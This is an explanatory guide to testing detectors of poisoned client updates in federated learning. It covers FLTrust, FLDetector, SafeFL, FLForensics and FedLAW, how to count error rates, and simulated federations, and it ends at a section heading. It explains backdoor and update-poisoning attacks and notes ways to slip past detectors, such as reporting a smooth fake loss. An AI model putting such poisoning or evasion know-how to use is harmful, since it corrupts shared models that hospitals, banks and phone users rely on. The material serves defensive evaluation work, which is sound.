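# How to test detectors of malicious client updates in federated learning

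## Background: federated learning, poisoned updates and detectors

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without any of them handing it over. A central server keeps the shared model. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only an update, which is the resulting change to the model's parameters. The server then combines the updates into a new version of the model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at Google and named it. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) lists uses including next-word prediction on Google's Android keyboard, credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank, and a drug-discovery project shared by more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

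Because the data stays with the clients, the server cannot check whether an update came from honest training. An attacker who controls a client can send any update. A detector is a procedure meant to identify malicious updates, or the clients that sent them, from what the server receives. To test a detector, the tester normally simulates the server and all the clients on ordinary computers. The tester chooses which clients are malicious, and so knows whether each flag is correct.

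### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round into five steps. The server selects some clients (phones might qualify only while idle, charging and on wi-fi). Those clients download the current model, and each computes an update on its own data. The server then collects and aggregates the updates, and applies the result to the shared model.

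Write $w_t$ for the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, $n_k$ for the number of training examples on client $k$, $n$ for the total over the clients taking part, and $F_k(w)$ for the average loss, a measure of prediction error, of model $w$ on client $k$'s data. In the simplest procedure, FedSGD, each client computes a single gradient, the direction in which its loss rises fastest:

$$g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$$

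The server then moves the model a short way against the weighted average of these gradients, with a learning rate $\eta$ setting the length of the step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

This needs a great many rounds, and rounds are expensive. McMahan and colleagues expected upload speeds of a megabyte per second or less, and devices that would join only a few rounds a day. Their remedy, FedAvg, gets more work out of each round. A client starts from $w_t$, splits its data into batches of $B$ examples, takes one gradient step per batch, and goes through its whole dataset $E$ times. If it ends with parameters $w_k$, its update is the difference from where it started, and the server adds the weighted average of the differences to the shared model:

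$$\Delta_k = w_k - w_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

If each client makes one pass over its data in a single batch, FedAvg reduces to FedSGD. With smaller batches and more passes, a client takes many steps before it sends anything. For example, a client with 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes takes 240 steps, compared with one in FedSGD. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of two separately trained digit-recognition models gave a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but a model better than either when they had started from the same ones. In FedAvg, every client starts the round from the same $w_t$.

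Papers define updates differently, which can confuse anyone reimplementing a detector. A FedSGD update is a gradient, which the server subtracts, while a FedAvg update is the local model minus the global model $w_t$, which the server adds. In some papers, clients send their whole local model instead, and the server can subtract $w_t$ to get the same difference.

The choice of procedure also affects how hard detection is. A full gradient depends only on the current model and the client's data, so it changes fairly smoothly from one round to the next. After 240 steps on shuffled batches, an update also depends on the order of the batches, and the models of benign clients with different data have had more steps in which to diverge.

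### Cross-silo and cross-device federations

Two kinds of federated learning are common in the literature. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations, usually no more than a hundred (Huang, Huang and Liu, *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, 2022). In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones and similar devices, and there may be millions of them. The boundary between the two is loose, and *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for anywhere from two organisations to hundreds.

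How often the same client takes part matters more for detection than the number of clients. Hospitals in a cross-silo federation normally take part in every round, and the server can identify each one. For cross-device training, Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round, drawn from a population of a million or more, over 500 to 10,000 rounds. A given device will probably take part once, and the server has no identifier to recognise it by if it returns. A detector that relies on a client's history therefore has ample data in cross-silo training but almost none in cross-device training.

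Any detector that scores individual updates needs access to each one. Some deployments prevent this by using secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update to the server. McMahan and colleagues counted it as a privacy advantage that averaging works without knowing which client sent which update, and a detector that identifies clients gives up this advantage.

### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

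An attacker can compromise genuine clients or register fake ones, and can use either for data poisoning or update poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the client's training data, for instance by swapping labels, and the client then trains as instructed. In update poisoning, which most papers call model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly and need not train a model. Data poisoning is a special case of update poisoning, since corrupted data affects the server only through the client's update. Avent and colleagues conjectured that update poisoning is strictly more powerful, but knew of no formal proof.

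Plain averaging offers no resistance to it. Suppose client $j$ knows or can guess the other updates and wants the average to equal some vector $v$ of its choosing. It only has to send

$$\Delta_j = \frac{n}{n_j}\Bigl(v - \sum_{k \neq j} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k\Bigr)$$

and the server will do the rest. The catch for the attacker is the factor $n/n_j$. A client with one per cent of the data must magnify its contribution a hundredfold, and an update of that size is easy to notice. Much of the craft in designing attacks goes into getting the effect without the bulk.

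Attackers also differ in what they want $v$ to do. An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor attack aims to lower accuracy only on inputs that carry a chosen feature, the trigger. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars and labels them as birds. The trained model recognises cars correctly unless they are green and carry the mark. The trigger can also occur naturally, such as the colour green on a car, in which case nobody has to tamper with the input. (Many papers use the term "targeted attack", some as a synonym for backdoor attack and others for a wider class that includes backdoor attacks.) A tester can detect a successful untargeted attack from the model's test accuracy, but can detect a successful backdoor this way only if they already know the trigger.

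In *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) showed that, for a simple linear model, how far malicious updates shift the result depends on how much the attacker alters the updates and on the malicious clients' share of the total weight. An attacker with a modest share must therefore either alter the updates heavily, which makes them stand out, or alter them slightly and do little damage. This is a fairly persuasive argument that detection should be easy when the attacker wants to wreck the whole model. It is much less persuasive for backdoors, where the attacker wants only a small change, and Avent and colleagues describe backdoor updates that looked and behaved largely like benign ones.

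### What a detector can compare an update with

An update is a long list of numbers. One of the small digit-recognition networks in the 2016 experiments had 1.66 million parameters. No single number is suspicious on its own, so a detector has to compare the update with others from the same round or with the client's past updates, or test it on reference data that the server holds.

FLAME, for example, compares clients within a round. According to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the server clusters the clients' models to find the ones that may be malicious. This requires no history or data, but benign clients must be in the majority and resemble one another. They may not resemble one another, because clients' data usually differ in kind and amount (data heterogeneity). A hospital with an unusual mix of patients, for instance, may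 send an update as odd as an attacker's. *ASMR* (2025), a paper on federated learning in medical imaging, points out that two well-known methods of this kind must also be told the number of malicious clients in advance. A real server would not know this number, but a tester running a simulation does, and can easily give the detector an advantage it would never have in use.

Comparing a client with its own past partly avoids the heterogeneity problem, because a client with unusual data tends to be unusual in the same way each round. The detector in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) tracks the loss that each client reports and, after a warm-up period, looks for sudden spikes or erratic movement. It needs neither gradients nor validation data. However, it relies on clients to report their loss truthfully, so a malicious client can evade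 it by reporting a smooth, plausible loss while sending a poisoned update.

FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, uses reference data. The server collects a small, clean "root" dataset for the task, possibly fewer than a hundred examples, and in each round trains on it as a client would. This gives it an update of its own, $\Delta_0$. Every client's update then receives a trust score, the cosine of the angle between it and $\Delta_0$, with negative values cut to zero:

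$$TS_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right)$$

An update's trust score is 1 if it points in the same direction as the server's update, $\Delta_0$, and 0 if the angle between them is 90 degrees or more. The server rescales all updates to the length of $\Delta_0$, so a client gains nothing by sending a very large one, and then averages them, weighted by trust score. The method depends on the root data resembling the clients' data.

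Li and colleagues instead use reference data to train an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it). They train a model centrally on public data, record its updates, and teach the autoencoder to reproduce them. An update that the autoencoder reconstructs badly is unlike those from normal training, so the detector flags every update whose reconstruction error exceeds the round's average. This cut-off adapts to each round, but some errors will always lie above the average, so the detector flags at least one client even when every client is benign.

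### FLDetector step by step

*FLDetector* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known detector that uses a client's past updates. It relies on the observation that a benign client computes the gradient of the same loss on the same data every round, so its update changes only because the shared model has changed. If a malicious client makes up its updates, they can change for other reasons.

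The server begins by predicting what each client should send. Zhang and colleagues assume that clients send one full gradient per round, as in FedSGD. Write $g_i^t$ for client $i$'s gradient in round $t$. The mean value theorem of calculus then gives, for a benign client,

$$g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + H_i^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $H_i^t$ is the Hessian of client $i$'s loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, averaged along the line between the two successive models. It describes how the gradient turns as the model moves. The server cannot compute it, having no access to the data, and for a model with a million parameters the matrix would have a trillion entries anyway. So the server estimates its effect with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation technique that infers curvature from the recent record: how far the shared model moved in each of the last $N$ rounds, and how much the aggregated update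 changed. One estimate, $\hat H^t$, serves for all clients. The prediction is

$$\hat g_i^t = g_i^{t-1} + \hat H^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Next the server measures the Euclidean distance between each client's predicted update and the one it received, and divides each distance by the sum over all clients. For example, if five clients have distances of 2, 2, 3, 2 and 11, the normalised values are 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.55. Normalising makes rounds comparable, but it also means that a jump in one client's distance lowers every other client's value.

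A client's suspicion score is the average of its normalised distances over the last $N$ rounds (ten by default), so a single noisy round has little effect on the score.

In the last step, the server decides which clients are malicious. It first uses the Gap statistic to check whether the scores form more than one group. This method sorts the scores into one cluster, then two, and so on, and compares how tight the clusters are with what the same procedure yields on uniformly random numbers. If a single group fits best, the server flags nobody and training continues. Otherwise, the server uses k-means to divide the clients into two clusters and flags everyone in the cluster with the higher average score. It then stops the training, removes the flagged clients and starts again with the rest. Zhang and colleagues switch the detector on at round 50 because updates in the first few dozen rounds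 can be unstable.

This scheme uses the boundary between the two clusters as its cutoff, so nobody has to choose a threshold. But if the benign clients fall into two groups, for example because half of them hold a different kind of data, the procedure can flag the group with the higher scores as readily as it would flag attackers.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a benign client's expected score is lower than a malicious client's, but the proof covers a narrow case. All clients draw their data from the same distribution, the server uses plain averaging, the loss is smooth, the learning rate is small, and every malicious client sends the exact negative of its true gradient in every round. What happens outside that case is easier to see after subtracting the prediction from the true gradient of a benign client:

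$$g_i^t - \hat g_i^t = (H_i^t - \hat H^t)\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

A benign client's distance thus depends on how much the curvature of its own loss differs from the shared estimate, and unusual data will tend to raise the distance. The equation also holds for a malicious client that corrupts its dataset once and then trains on it as instructed, because its updates are consistent with one another and with the corrupted data. FLDetector should therefore detect invented updates more reliably than pure data poisoning. Under FedAvg, with many local steps, the equation no longer holds exactly for any client. Zhang and colleagues note that clients may take several steps, but assume a single one for simplicity.

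The method also needs the same client's update from the previous round. This requirement is easy to meet in a cross-silo federation, but Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, judge that detectors needing such a continuous record are incompatible with the cross-device setting.

### SafeFL and synthetic reference data

Dou and colleagues object that FLTrust needs clean data resembling the clients' data, which a server will rarely have. Their detector, SafeFL, generates artificial data instead. During the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server clusters the clients' models and aggregates only the largest cluster, assuming that most clients are benign and that benign models lie close together. It stores the shared model from each round, then constructs a hundred artificial training examples that reproduce the path those stored models took. It picks two stored models 15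 rounds apart, trains the earlier one for 15 steps on the artificial examples, measures how far the result is from the later one, and adjusts the examples to reduce that distance. It repeats this 5,000 to 10,000 times, depending on the dataset. The finished examples need not resemble real data, as long as benign and malicious models perform differently on them.

From then on, a client's suspicion score is the loss of its model on the synthetic examples. One variant, SafeFL-ML, flags every client whose loss is above the median, which means half the clients in every round, regardless of their behavior. With 30 malicious clients among 100, it would flag 20 of the 70 benign ones even if it ranked every client perfectly. The other variant, SafeFL-CL, clusters the losses and keeps the largest cluster, so it has no fixed quota. In both variants, the server ignores a flagged client for that round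 only.

SafeFL doesn't require clean data, but it relies on the first training rounds being free of malicious influence. Its synthetic examples imitate the models from those rounds, so if malicious clients get into the largest cluster during that period, they influence the examples later used to evaluate them.

### Detection and robust aggregation

Detectors are easy to confuse with robust aggregation, an older defence that replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of a few extreme updates. Median takes the middle value of each parameter across the clients. Trimmed mean drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. If five clients propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 9.0 for a parameter, the plain average is 2.64, while the median and the trimmed mean with $k = 1$ are both 1.1. Krum selects one client's entire update, the one with the smallest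 total squared distance to its nearest neighbours.

None of these rules identifies which clients are malicious. In the example, trimmed mean discards the 0.9 along with the 9.0, and for the next parameter it may discard the values of two other clients. Krum discards every update but one, and most of the discarded updates may well be benign. Li and colleagues distinguish robust rules from detectors on this basis, because robust rules tolerate malicious updates without telling them apart from normal ones. An operator who wants to expel an attacker, or to avoid paying it a reward for taking part, needs a detector to identify it.

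Detectors and robust aggregation rules often work together in practice. Zhang and colleagues designed FLDetector to remove most of the malicious clients so that a robust rule could cope with the few it missed. This complicates testing, because a model may survive an attack unharmed because of the aggregation rule, even if the detector caught few malicious clients. Some methods could also be classed as either. Dou and colleagues class FLTrust as a detector, treating updates with a positive trust score as benign, whereas Khan and colleagues class it as a way of re-weighting updates. Anyone testing FLTrust as a detector must first decide to count a score of zero as a flag.

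### Counting right and wrong flags

Once a detector does issue flags, each case it judges ends in one of four ways. A flag on a malicious client is a true positive and a flag on a benign client is a false positive. A malicious client that escapes is a false negative, and a benign client left alone is a true negative. Take an invented federation of 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, in which a detector flags 24:

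| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 16 (true positives) | 4 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Benign clients | 8 (false positives) | 72 (true negatives) | 80 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious cases that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80 per cent. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of malicious cases that it misses, here 4 of 20, or 20 per cent. The two rates always add up to 100 per cent. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that the detector flags, here 8 of 80, or 10 per cent. Because the FPR is a share of benign cases rather than of flags, it can be 10 per cent even when a third of the flags are wrong, as here (8 of 24).

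Neither the TPR nor the FPR means much without the other, because a detector can get a TPR of 100 per cent by flagging every client, or an FPR of zero by flagging none.

The rates also depend on what counts as a case. Zhang and colleagues count clients, because FLDetector classifies them once and permanently removes those it flags. Dou and colleagues have the detector classify every client afresh in each round and average the rates over all rounds. Under the first convention, an FPR of 10 per cent in the federation above means that eight benign clients are permanently removed. Under the second, it could mean that each of the 80 benign clients is excluded from one round in ten, or that the same eight are excluded from every round.

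## Stating what the detector is supposed to detect

Before the first run, a tester should write down what the detector classifies, which cases count as malicious, what information the server has, and when the detector outputs a verdict. A tester who decides these points after seeing the results can usually find an interpretation in which the detector did well.

### Updates, clients and alarms

A detector can judge a single update or a client over the whole training. It can also judge the run as a whole and raise an alarm that an attack is under way. Suppose that ten clients, two of them malicious, train for ten rounds, and that both malicious clients attack in every round. The detector flags one of them in seven rounds and the other in one. It also flags each of the eight benign clients once. These sixteen flags give very different error rates depending on the unit:

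| Unit and rule | Malicious cases flagged | Benign cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Update | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Client, after one flag | 2 of 2 (100%) | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Client, after five flags | 1 of 2 (50%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| Alarm, after any flag in the run | 1 of 1 | no clean run |

An operator who expels clients after one flag would expel every client in the federation, while one who waits for five flags would keep every benign client and catch one of the two attackers. A claim about clients therefore has to include the rule for deciding, from the flags on a client's updates, whether that client is malicious. The tester should fix that rule in advance, as part of the detector.

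The alarm's false positive rate can't be measured in this example because the only run contained an attack. Measuring it requires clean runs, which have no malicious clients, and each clean run supplies only one case. False alarms would be frequent here. If the detector has a 10 per cent chance of flagging each benign update, independently of the others, a clean round with ten clients produces at least one flag 65 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.9^{10}$), and a clean run of ten rounds almost always does.

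The right unit to count depends on what the operator will do with a flag. If the server only leaves a suspicious update out of one round, the tester should count updates. If the operator will expel the client from the federation, the tester should count clients. Some detectors trigger a response between these two. The one in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* keeps a client at reduced weight for several rounds after it detects an anomaly, so one mistaken decision reduces a benign client's influence in all of those rounds. Counting affected rounds would capture this effect, which counting decisions would understate.

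### Which cases count as malicious

Although the tester assigns the roles, some cases still need a ruling.

A malicious client may train honestly in nine rounds out of ten. If the detector classifies clients, this one counts as malicious in every round, because the attacker controls it. If the detector classifies updates, the client's honest updates should count as benign, because an honest client with the same data would have sent the same ones. If they were labelled malicious, a detector that flagged every bad update and nothing else would have a true positive rate (TPR) of only 10 per cent on this client.

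Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, tested such part-time attackers on their method FLForensics, which starts from one input that the finished model got wrong and works out which clients caused the error. They scored the method by client, with 20 malicious clients among 100. When each malicious client attacked with probability 0.5 in each round, FLForensics missed 10 per cent of them, and at a probability of 0.2 it missed 35 per cent. It missed none when they attacked on a fixed schedule of every second, fifth or tenth round. The fixed schedules may have been an easier test than they look, though, because the server stored updates only every tenth round. Since 2, 5 and 10 all divide 10, the stored rounds were either all attacked or all honest if the malicious clients attacked in the same rounds as one another.

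A benign client with faulty labels or a broken sensor is harder to classify. Its updates may be identical to those of an attacker who swaps labels on purpose, so no detector that uses only updates can determine intent. The field's terminology further blurs the distinction between faulty and malicious clients. *ASMR* calls the updates it targets "malfunctioning", a word that would also fit updates from a miscalibrated scanner, but attributes them to malicious clients that intend to harm the model.

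How the tester counts honest but faulty clients affects the figures. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, 5 are honest but faulty and 75 are sound, and the detector flags 18, 4 and 3 of them respectively. If the faulty clients count as benign, the FPR is 7 of 80, or 8.8 per cent. If the tester leaves them out, it is 3 of 75, or 4 per cent. If they count as malicious, because the operator wants bad data kept out of the model whatever its source, the FPR is also 4 per cent, but the TPR falls from 90 to 88 per cent. It seems best to report the faulty clients separately, with the share flagged, because an operator may well want to know about a broken sensor but would respond to it differently than to an attack.

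A malicious client's attack may also fail. Jia and colleagues varied the trigger in a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and recorded the attack success rate, which is the share of trigger-carrying inputs that the final model misclassifies as the attacker wants. With a black trigger, the success rate was zero, and FLForensics missed all 20 malicious clients and flagged 10 of the 80 benign ones. A white two-by-two-pixel square gave practically the same result. With a three-by-three square, the success rate rose to 14 per cent, and FLForensics made no errors.

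Whether the black trigger exposed a failure depends on the definition of a malicious client, and Jia and colleagues in effect use two. Their proofs define malicious clients by effect: in every stored round, a malicious client's update must leave the model at least as inclined towards the attacker's chosen error as a benign client's update would. Their experiments label clients by who controls them. Clients whose trigger does nothing may not be malicious in the first sense, and then missing them is no mistake. The ten benign clients that FLForensics flagged are an error under both definitions. (In practice nobody would have started the investigation, since an attack with a success rate of zero leaves no misclassified input to start from.)

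For most tests, it is better to label updates by whether an attacker controls the client, and to report the attack success rate beside the error rates. An attack may fail only because the aggregation rule blocked it, and the attacker can still use the client to try another. If the tester drops failed attacks from the count afterwards, the detector's measured error rate can fall because the aggregation rule blocked attacks that the detector missed.

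### What the server receives

A detector's measured error rates apply only when it has the same information that it had during the test. Khan and colleagues sort defences by whether the server has its own data and by how much information it receives about each client's update. Most published work assumes that the server receives every update in full. In Cronus, however, one of the defences they classify, clients send their models' predictions instead of parameters, so a detector that measures distances between parameter updates would have no updates to compare.

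Under secure aggregation the server sees only the sum of the updates, so it can't judge single updates or clients. It can only raise an alarm, for example when the summed update hurts accuracy on data that the server holds. The server could ask for separate sums from small groups and flag whole groups, but this may not narrow the search much. If 20 per cent of a large population is malicious and the server forms random groups of ten, about 89 per cent of the groups contain at least one attacker.

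Privacy noise leaves individual updates visible but blurs them. In local differential privacy, each client adds random noise to its update before sending it, to limit what the update reveals about its data. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Noise in two different updates points in unrelated directions, so for two updates of length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ the cosine of the angle between them shrinks to roughly

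$$\cos_{\text{noisy}} \approx \frac{\cos_{\text{clean}}}{1 + \sigma^2 d / \lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

When clients add noise with $\sigma = 0.001$ to updates of length 1 in a network with 1.66 million parameters, a cosine similarity of 0.8 between two updates falls to 0.3. A detector with a threshold tuned on clean updates might flag nearly every client. In another common arrangement, the server adds the noise after combining the updates, so the detector can work on clean ones. A test report that mentions only "differential privacy" doesn't specify which arrangement the test used.

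If the server holds reference data, the report should give its size and origin. Jia and colleagues gave FLTrust 50 clean examples from the same distribution as the task's training data, which is close to the best case for reference data. They also gave two rival tracing methods from centralised machine learning an advantage by letting them inspect the clients' private training data. On CIFAR-10, under an attack in which malicious clients train on trigger-carrying examples, one of these methods misclassified 10 of the 100 clients when it had that access and 15 when it had only the updates.

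### Verdicts during and after training

A detector that identifies attackers during training can still protect the model, so the round in which it identifies them is part of the result. A detector that identifies every attacker in round 1,900 of 2,000 has the same final TPR as one that does so in round 60, but it lets poisoned updates into the model for 1,900 rounds first.

FLForensics reaches its verdict after training, when the model is already in use. It assumes that the defences failed and that someone has found a target input, meaning an input that the model misclassifies because of the attack. During training, the server has stored the shared model and all the clients' updates at regular intervals. Call the target input $x$, the wrong label $y$, and the model's loss on that pair $\ell(x, y; w)$. This loss is small when the model confidently gives the wrong label. For a small change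 in the parameters, the loss changes by about its gradient times the change. The server therefore estimates how far each client pushed the model towards the error by treating that client's update as if it had been the only one:

$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot \Delta_i^t$$

The sum runs over the stored rounds in which client $i$ took part, and $\eta_t$ is the server's learning rate. A large positive score means the client's updates made the wrong label more likely.

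Benign clients can get high scores too. If the wrong label is "bird", a client with many pictures of birds pushes the model towards "bird" for every input. FLForensics therefore computes a second score, $s_i'$, for an input of random pixels with the same label. Benign clients with many bird pictures score high on both inputs, whereas attackers score high only on the target input. The server clusters the clients by their two scores and keeps the clusters whose average $s_i$ is positive. For each kept cluster, it divides the average $s_i'$ by the average $s_i$ and flags the cluster if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for all the kept clusters together.

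That last rule will blame some clients even when an ordinary model error triggers the investigation, as long as any cluster has a positive average score. This happens because the combined ratio is a weighted average of the clusters' own ratios, so at least one kept cluster always lies at or below it. Jia and colleagues recognise that their method depends on a genuine target input, and they propose a preliminary check that looks for a clear difference between the two scores. The check correctly classified 96 per cent of 50 target inputs and 98 per cent of 50 ordinary errors. A test of the whole procedure should include this check's mistakes.

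Given a genuine target input, FLForensics never flagged more than 3.8 per cent of benign clients or missed more than 12.5 per cent of malicious ones across five datasets and three attacks. The 12.5 per cent was one of only eight malicious clients in that federation. Without the second score, FLForensics wrongly flagged between 10 and 16 per cent of benign clients in 13 of the 15 combinations of dataset and attack. It doesn't work for untargeted attacks, which have no target input.

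FLDetector, tested on the same datasets and attacks, often failed badly. Under one attack that keeps malicious updates close to benign ones, it separated the malicious clients from the benign ones perfectly on three of the datasets, but then flagged the benign group. These figures are not a fair basis for ranking the two methods, because FLForensics had a known bad input and a record of the whole training, and FLDetector had neither. FLDetector may also prevent the damage, while FLForensics can only help to repair it. In the case where FLForensics missed two of 20 attackers, retraining without the flagged clients cut the attack success rate from 17.4 to 5.6 per cent.

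Tracing after the fact requires the server to store models and updates. For CIFAR-10, these took up 15 gigabytes, and someone who broke into the server after training could read them.

### Turning weights into flags

To get error rates for a defence that only reweights or discards updates, a tester has to decide what counts as a flag. FedLAW, the method in Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, shows what can go wrong. It treats the clients' weights $a_i$ as something to learn along with the model, by solving

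$$\min_{w,\,a} \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i F_i(w), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = 1, \quad 0 \le a_i \le t$$

with the further condition that at most $s$ of the $n$ weights may be above zero. In each round the server takes a trial step with the current weights, sends the resulting model to the clients, and asks for their losses and gradients. It then shifts weight away from clients that report high losses and towards clients whose gradients agree with the weighted average. It keeps the $s$ largest weights, sets the rest to zero, adjusts those it kept so that they satisfy the other conditions, and takes the real step.

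To score FedLAW as a detector, Parsa and colleagues count a client as flagged when its weight is 0.0001 or less. They simulated 200 clients, so equal weights would be 0.005 each, fifty times the cut-off. In one of the hardest cases, with 80 malicious clients, very uneven data and a mixture of two attacks, the precision (the share of flagged clients that were malicious) was 0.848 and the TPR was 0.899. FedLAW therefore flagged about 72 of the 80 malicious clients and about 13 of the 120 benign ones.

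However, the number of flags was nearly fixed in advance. In these experiments $s$ equalled the true number of benign clients, here 120, so at least 80 clients had to end up with a weight of zero. The upper limit $t$ on each weight was $1/(s-10)$, or 1/110, so at least 110 clients needed a substantial weight for the total to reach 1. FedLAW would therefore have flagged between 80 and 90 clients whatever updates they sent. With the same settings and no attackers, it would have flagged at least 80 of the 200 benign clients. The result does show that FedLAW ranks clients well, since 85 random flags would have caught about 34 attackers, but it is weak evidence of whether FedLAW can estimate the number of attackers. Parsa and colleagues suggest that an operator who doesn't know the number of benign clients start with $s = n$ and lower it gradually. Error rates for that version would be more informative.

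A tester should set the cut-off as a fraction of an equal share, because an equal share among 10,000 clients is 0.0001, and the same rule would flag all of them if their weights were equal. Even with such a cut-off, an attacker whose weight has shrunk to 4 per cent of an equal share counts as a complete miss, although it can do little harm. A benign client with difficult data may lose its weight just because it reports high losses. The tester also has to name the round at which to read the weights. FedLAW suppressed label-swapping attackers at once but backdoor attackers only gradually, so reading the weights early in a backdoor run would give a lower TPR than reading them later.

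Parsa and colleagues regard precision as less critical when most clients are benign. That is reasonable if the only aim is an accurate model, because training can succeed without a few honest contributors. But if flagged clients are expelled, wrongly flagging 13 organisations is a serious problem.

Other defences need different conversions. For trimmed mean, a tester would have to choose a cut-off and flag each client that had more than that share of its parameters discarded by the rule.

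### What published evaluations do

Khan and colleagues examined the experiments in 50 papers that propose defences against poisoning. They call the papers "top-tier" but give no search terms or rules for inclusion. An earlier workshop version, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, dates its 50 papers to the preceding five years, although the 2025 list includes one from 2016. The 2025 survey identifies six pitfalls:

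| Pitfall | How common among the 50 papers |
|---|---|
| Datasets too easy to reveal damage | about 30% rely on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits |
| Clients with similar data | about 50% give all clients data from the same distribution |
| Slow training algorithm | about 40% use FedSGD |
| Limited federation types | only 24% test a cross-device federation |
| Naive attacks | about 40% use only simple ones, such as random noise or swapped labels |
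| Accuracy reported only for the shared model | only 4% also report it client by client |

The attack figure may make the field's testing look more rigorous than it is, because the 2023 version found that over 95 per cent of papers did not test against the strongest attacks then known. The choice of data and attack also affects how well detectors perform. When Khan and colleagues re-tested FLDetector, it missed every attacker on a more varied dataset and many attackers that used an attack designed to evade it.

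Many of the 50 papers propose robust aggregation rules rather than detectors, and the same pitfall can affect the two differently. FedSGD needs more rounds than FedAvg, which gives attackers more time and makes a robust rule look worse. But FedSGD favours FLDetector, whose predictions assume one full gradient per round. The survey also did not record which unit each paper judged or how it labelled doubtful clients, so it can't show how often papers omit this information.

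The MNIST figure is worth quoting with some care. According to the abstract of the 2025 survey, about 30 per cent of papers use MNIST alone, but the survey's own list shows only six such papers, or 12 per cent. The workshop version says that 30 per cent base most of their conclusions on MNIST alone, which fits the list better because it would include papers that also tried other datasets.

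## Choosing the number of clients, their participation and the share of attackers

A detector can do well in one simulated federation and badly in another because the two differ in the number of clients, how often each client takes part, or how many clients the attacker controls. The examples below use two invented federations.

Federation A has 100 organisations, and an attacker controls 20 of them. All 100 take part in every round. Federation B has 100,000 phones, and an attacker controls 100 of them (0.1 per cent). The server draws 50 phones at random in each round. Both federations train for 1,000 rounds. Federation A resembles the usual published test, and Khan and colleagues call its 20 per cent share of attackers a common benchmark. Federation B is closer to training on real phones.

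### What the detector meets in each federation

In Federation A, the detector receives 20 updates from malicious clients and 80 from benign ones in every round. After 1,000 rounds, it has a complete history of every client, including 20,000 malicious updates if the attackers attack in every round.

In Federation B, each phone that the server draws has a 0.1 per cent chance of being malicious. A round therefore contains $50 \times 0.001 = 0.05$ malicious updates on average, or one every 20 rounds. The chance that a given round contains any at all is

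$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

Over 1,000 rounds, the detector in Federation B receives 50,000 updates, of which about 50 are malicious. Federation B has five times as many attackers as Federation A but produces 1/400 as many malicious updates. The number varies by chance, so one run might contain 36 malicious updates and another 64.

About 95 per cent of Federation B's rounds are therefore free of malicious updates, and whether a detector is usable depends largely on how it behaves in those rounds. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it would raise about 500 false flags and at most 50 correct ones. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for backdoor attacks and defences, measured false alarms separately in rounds without attackers. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer, FLAME flagged 39 per cent of benign updates in such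 rounds. In Federation B, that rate would exclude about 20 of the 50 phones in an ordinary round. A version of Krum adapted to flag updates raised no false alarms, but only because the server was told how many malicious updates each round contained, which in these rounds was zero.

Detectors that rely on each client's history have little data to use in Federation B, where a phone takes part 0.5 times on average in 1,000 rounds. About 61 per cent of phones never take part, 30 per cent do so once, and 9 per cent more than once. Two consecutive rounds share only $50 \times 50 / 100{,}000 = 0.025$ phones on average, so FLDetector would have the previous-round update it needs for only about 25 of the 50,000 updates. Using a phone's most recent update, however old, would not help much, because about four in five updates come from phones taking part for the first time.

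Dao and colleagues tested FLDetector on a federation of 100 clients, with 10 drawn per round and 10 per cent of clients malicious. It caught 20 per cent of malicious updates, and 40 per cent of its flags were correct. Both figures were the same for five quite different backdoor attacks, which suggests that the flags did not depend on what the attackers sent. With 3,550 clients and 30 drawn per round, fewer than 11 per cent of its flags were correct, about what random flagging would achieve.

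### How attackers come to take part

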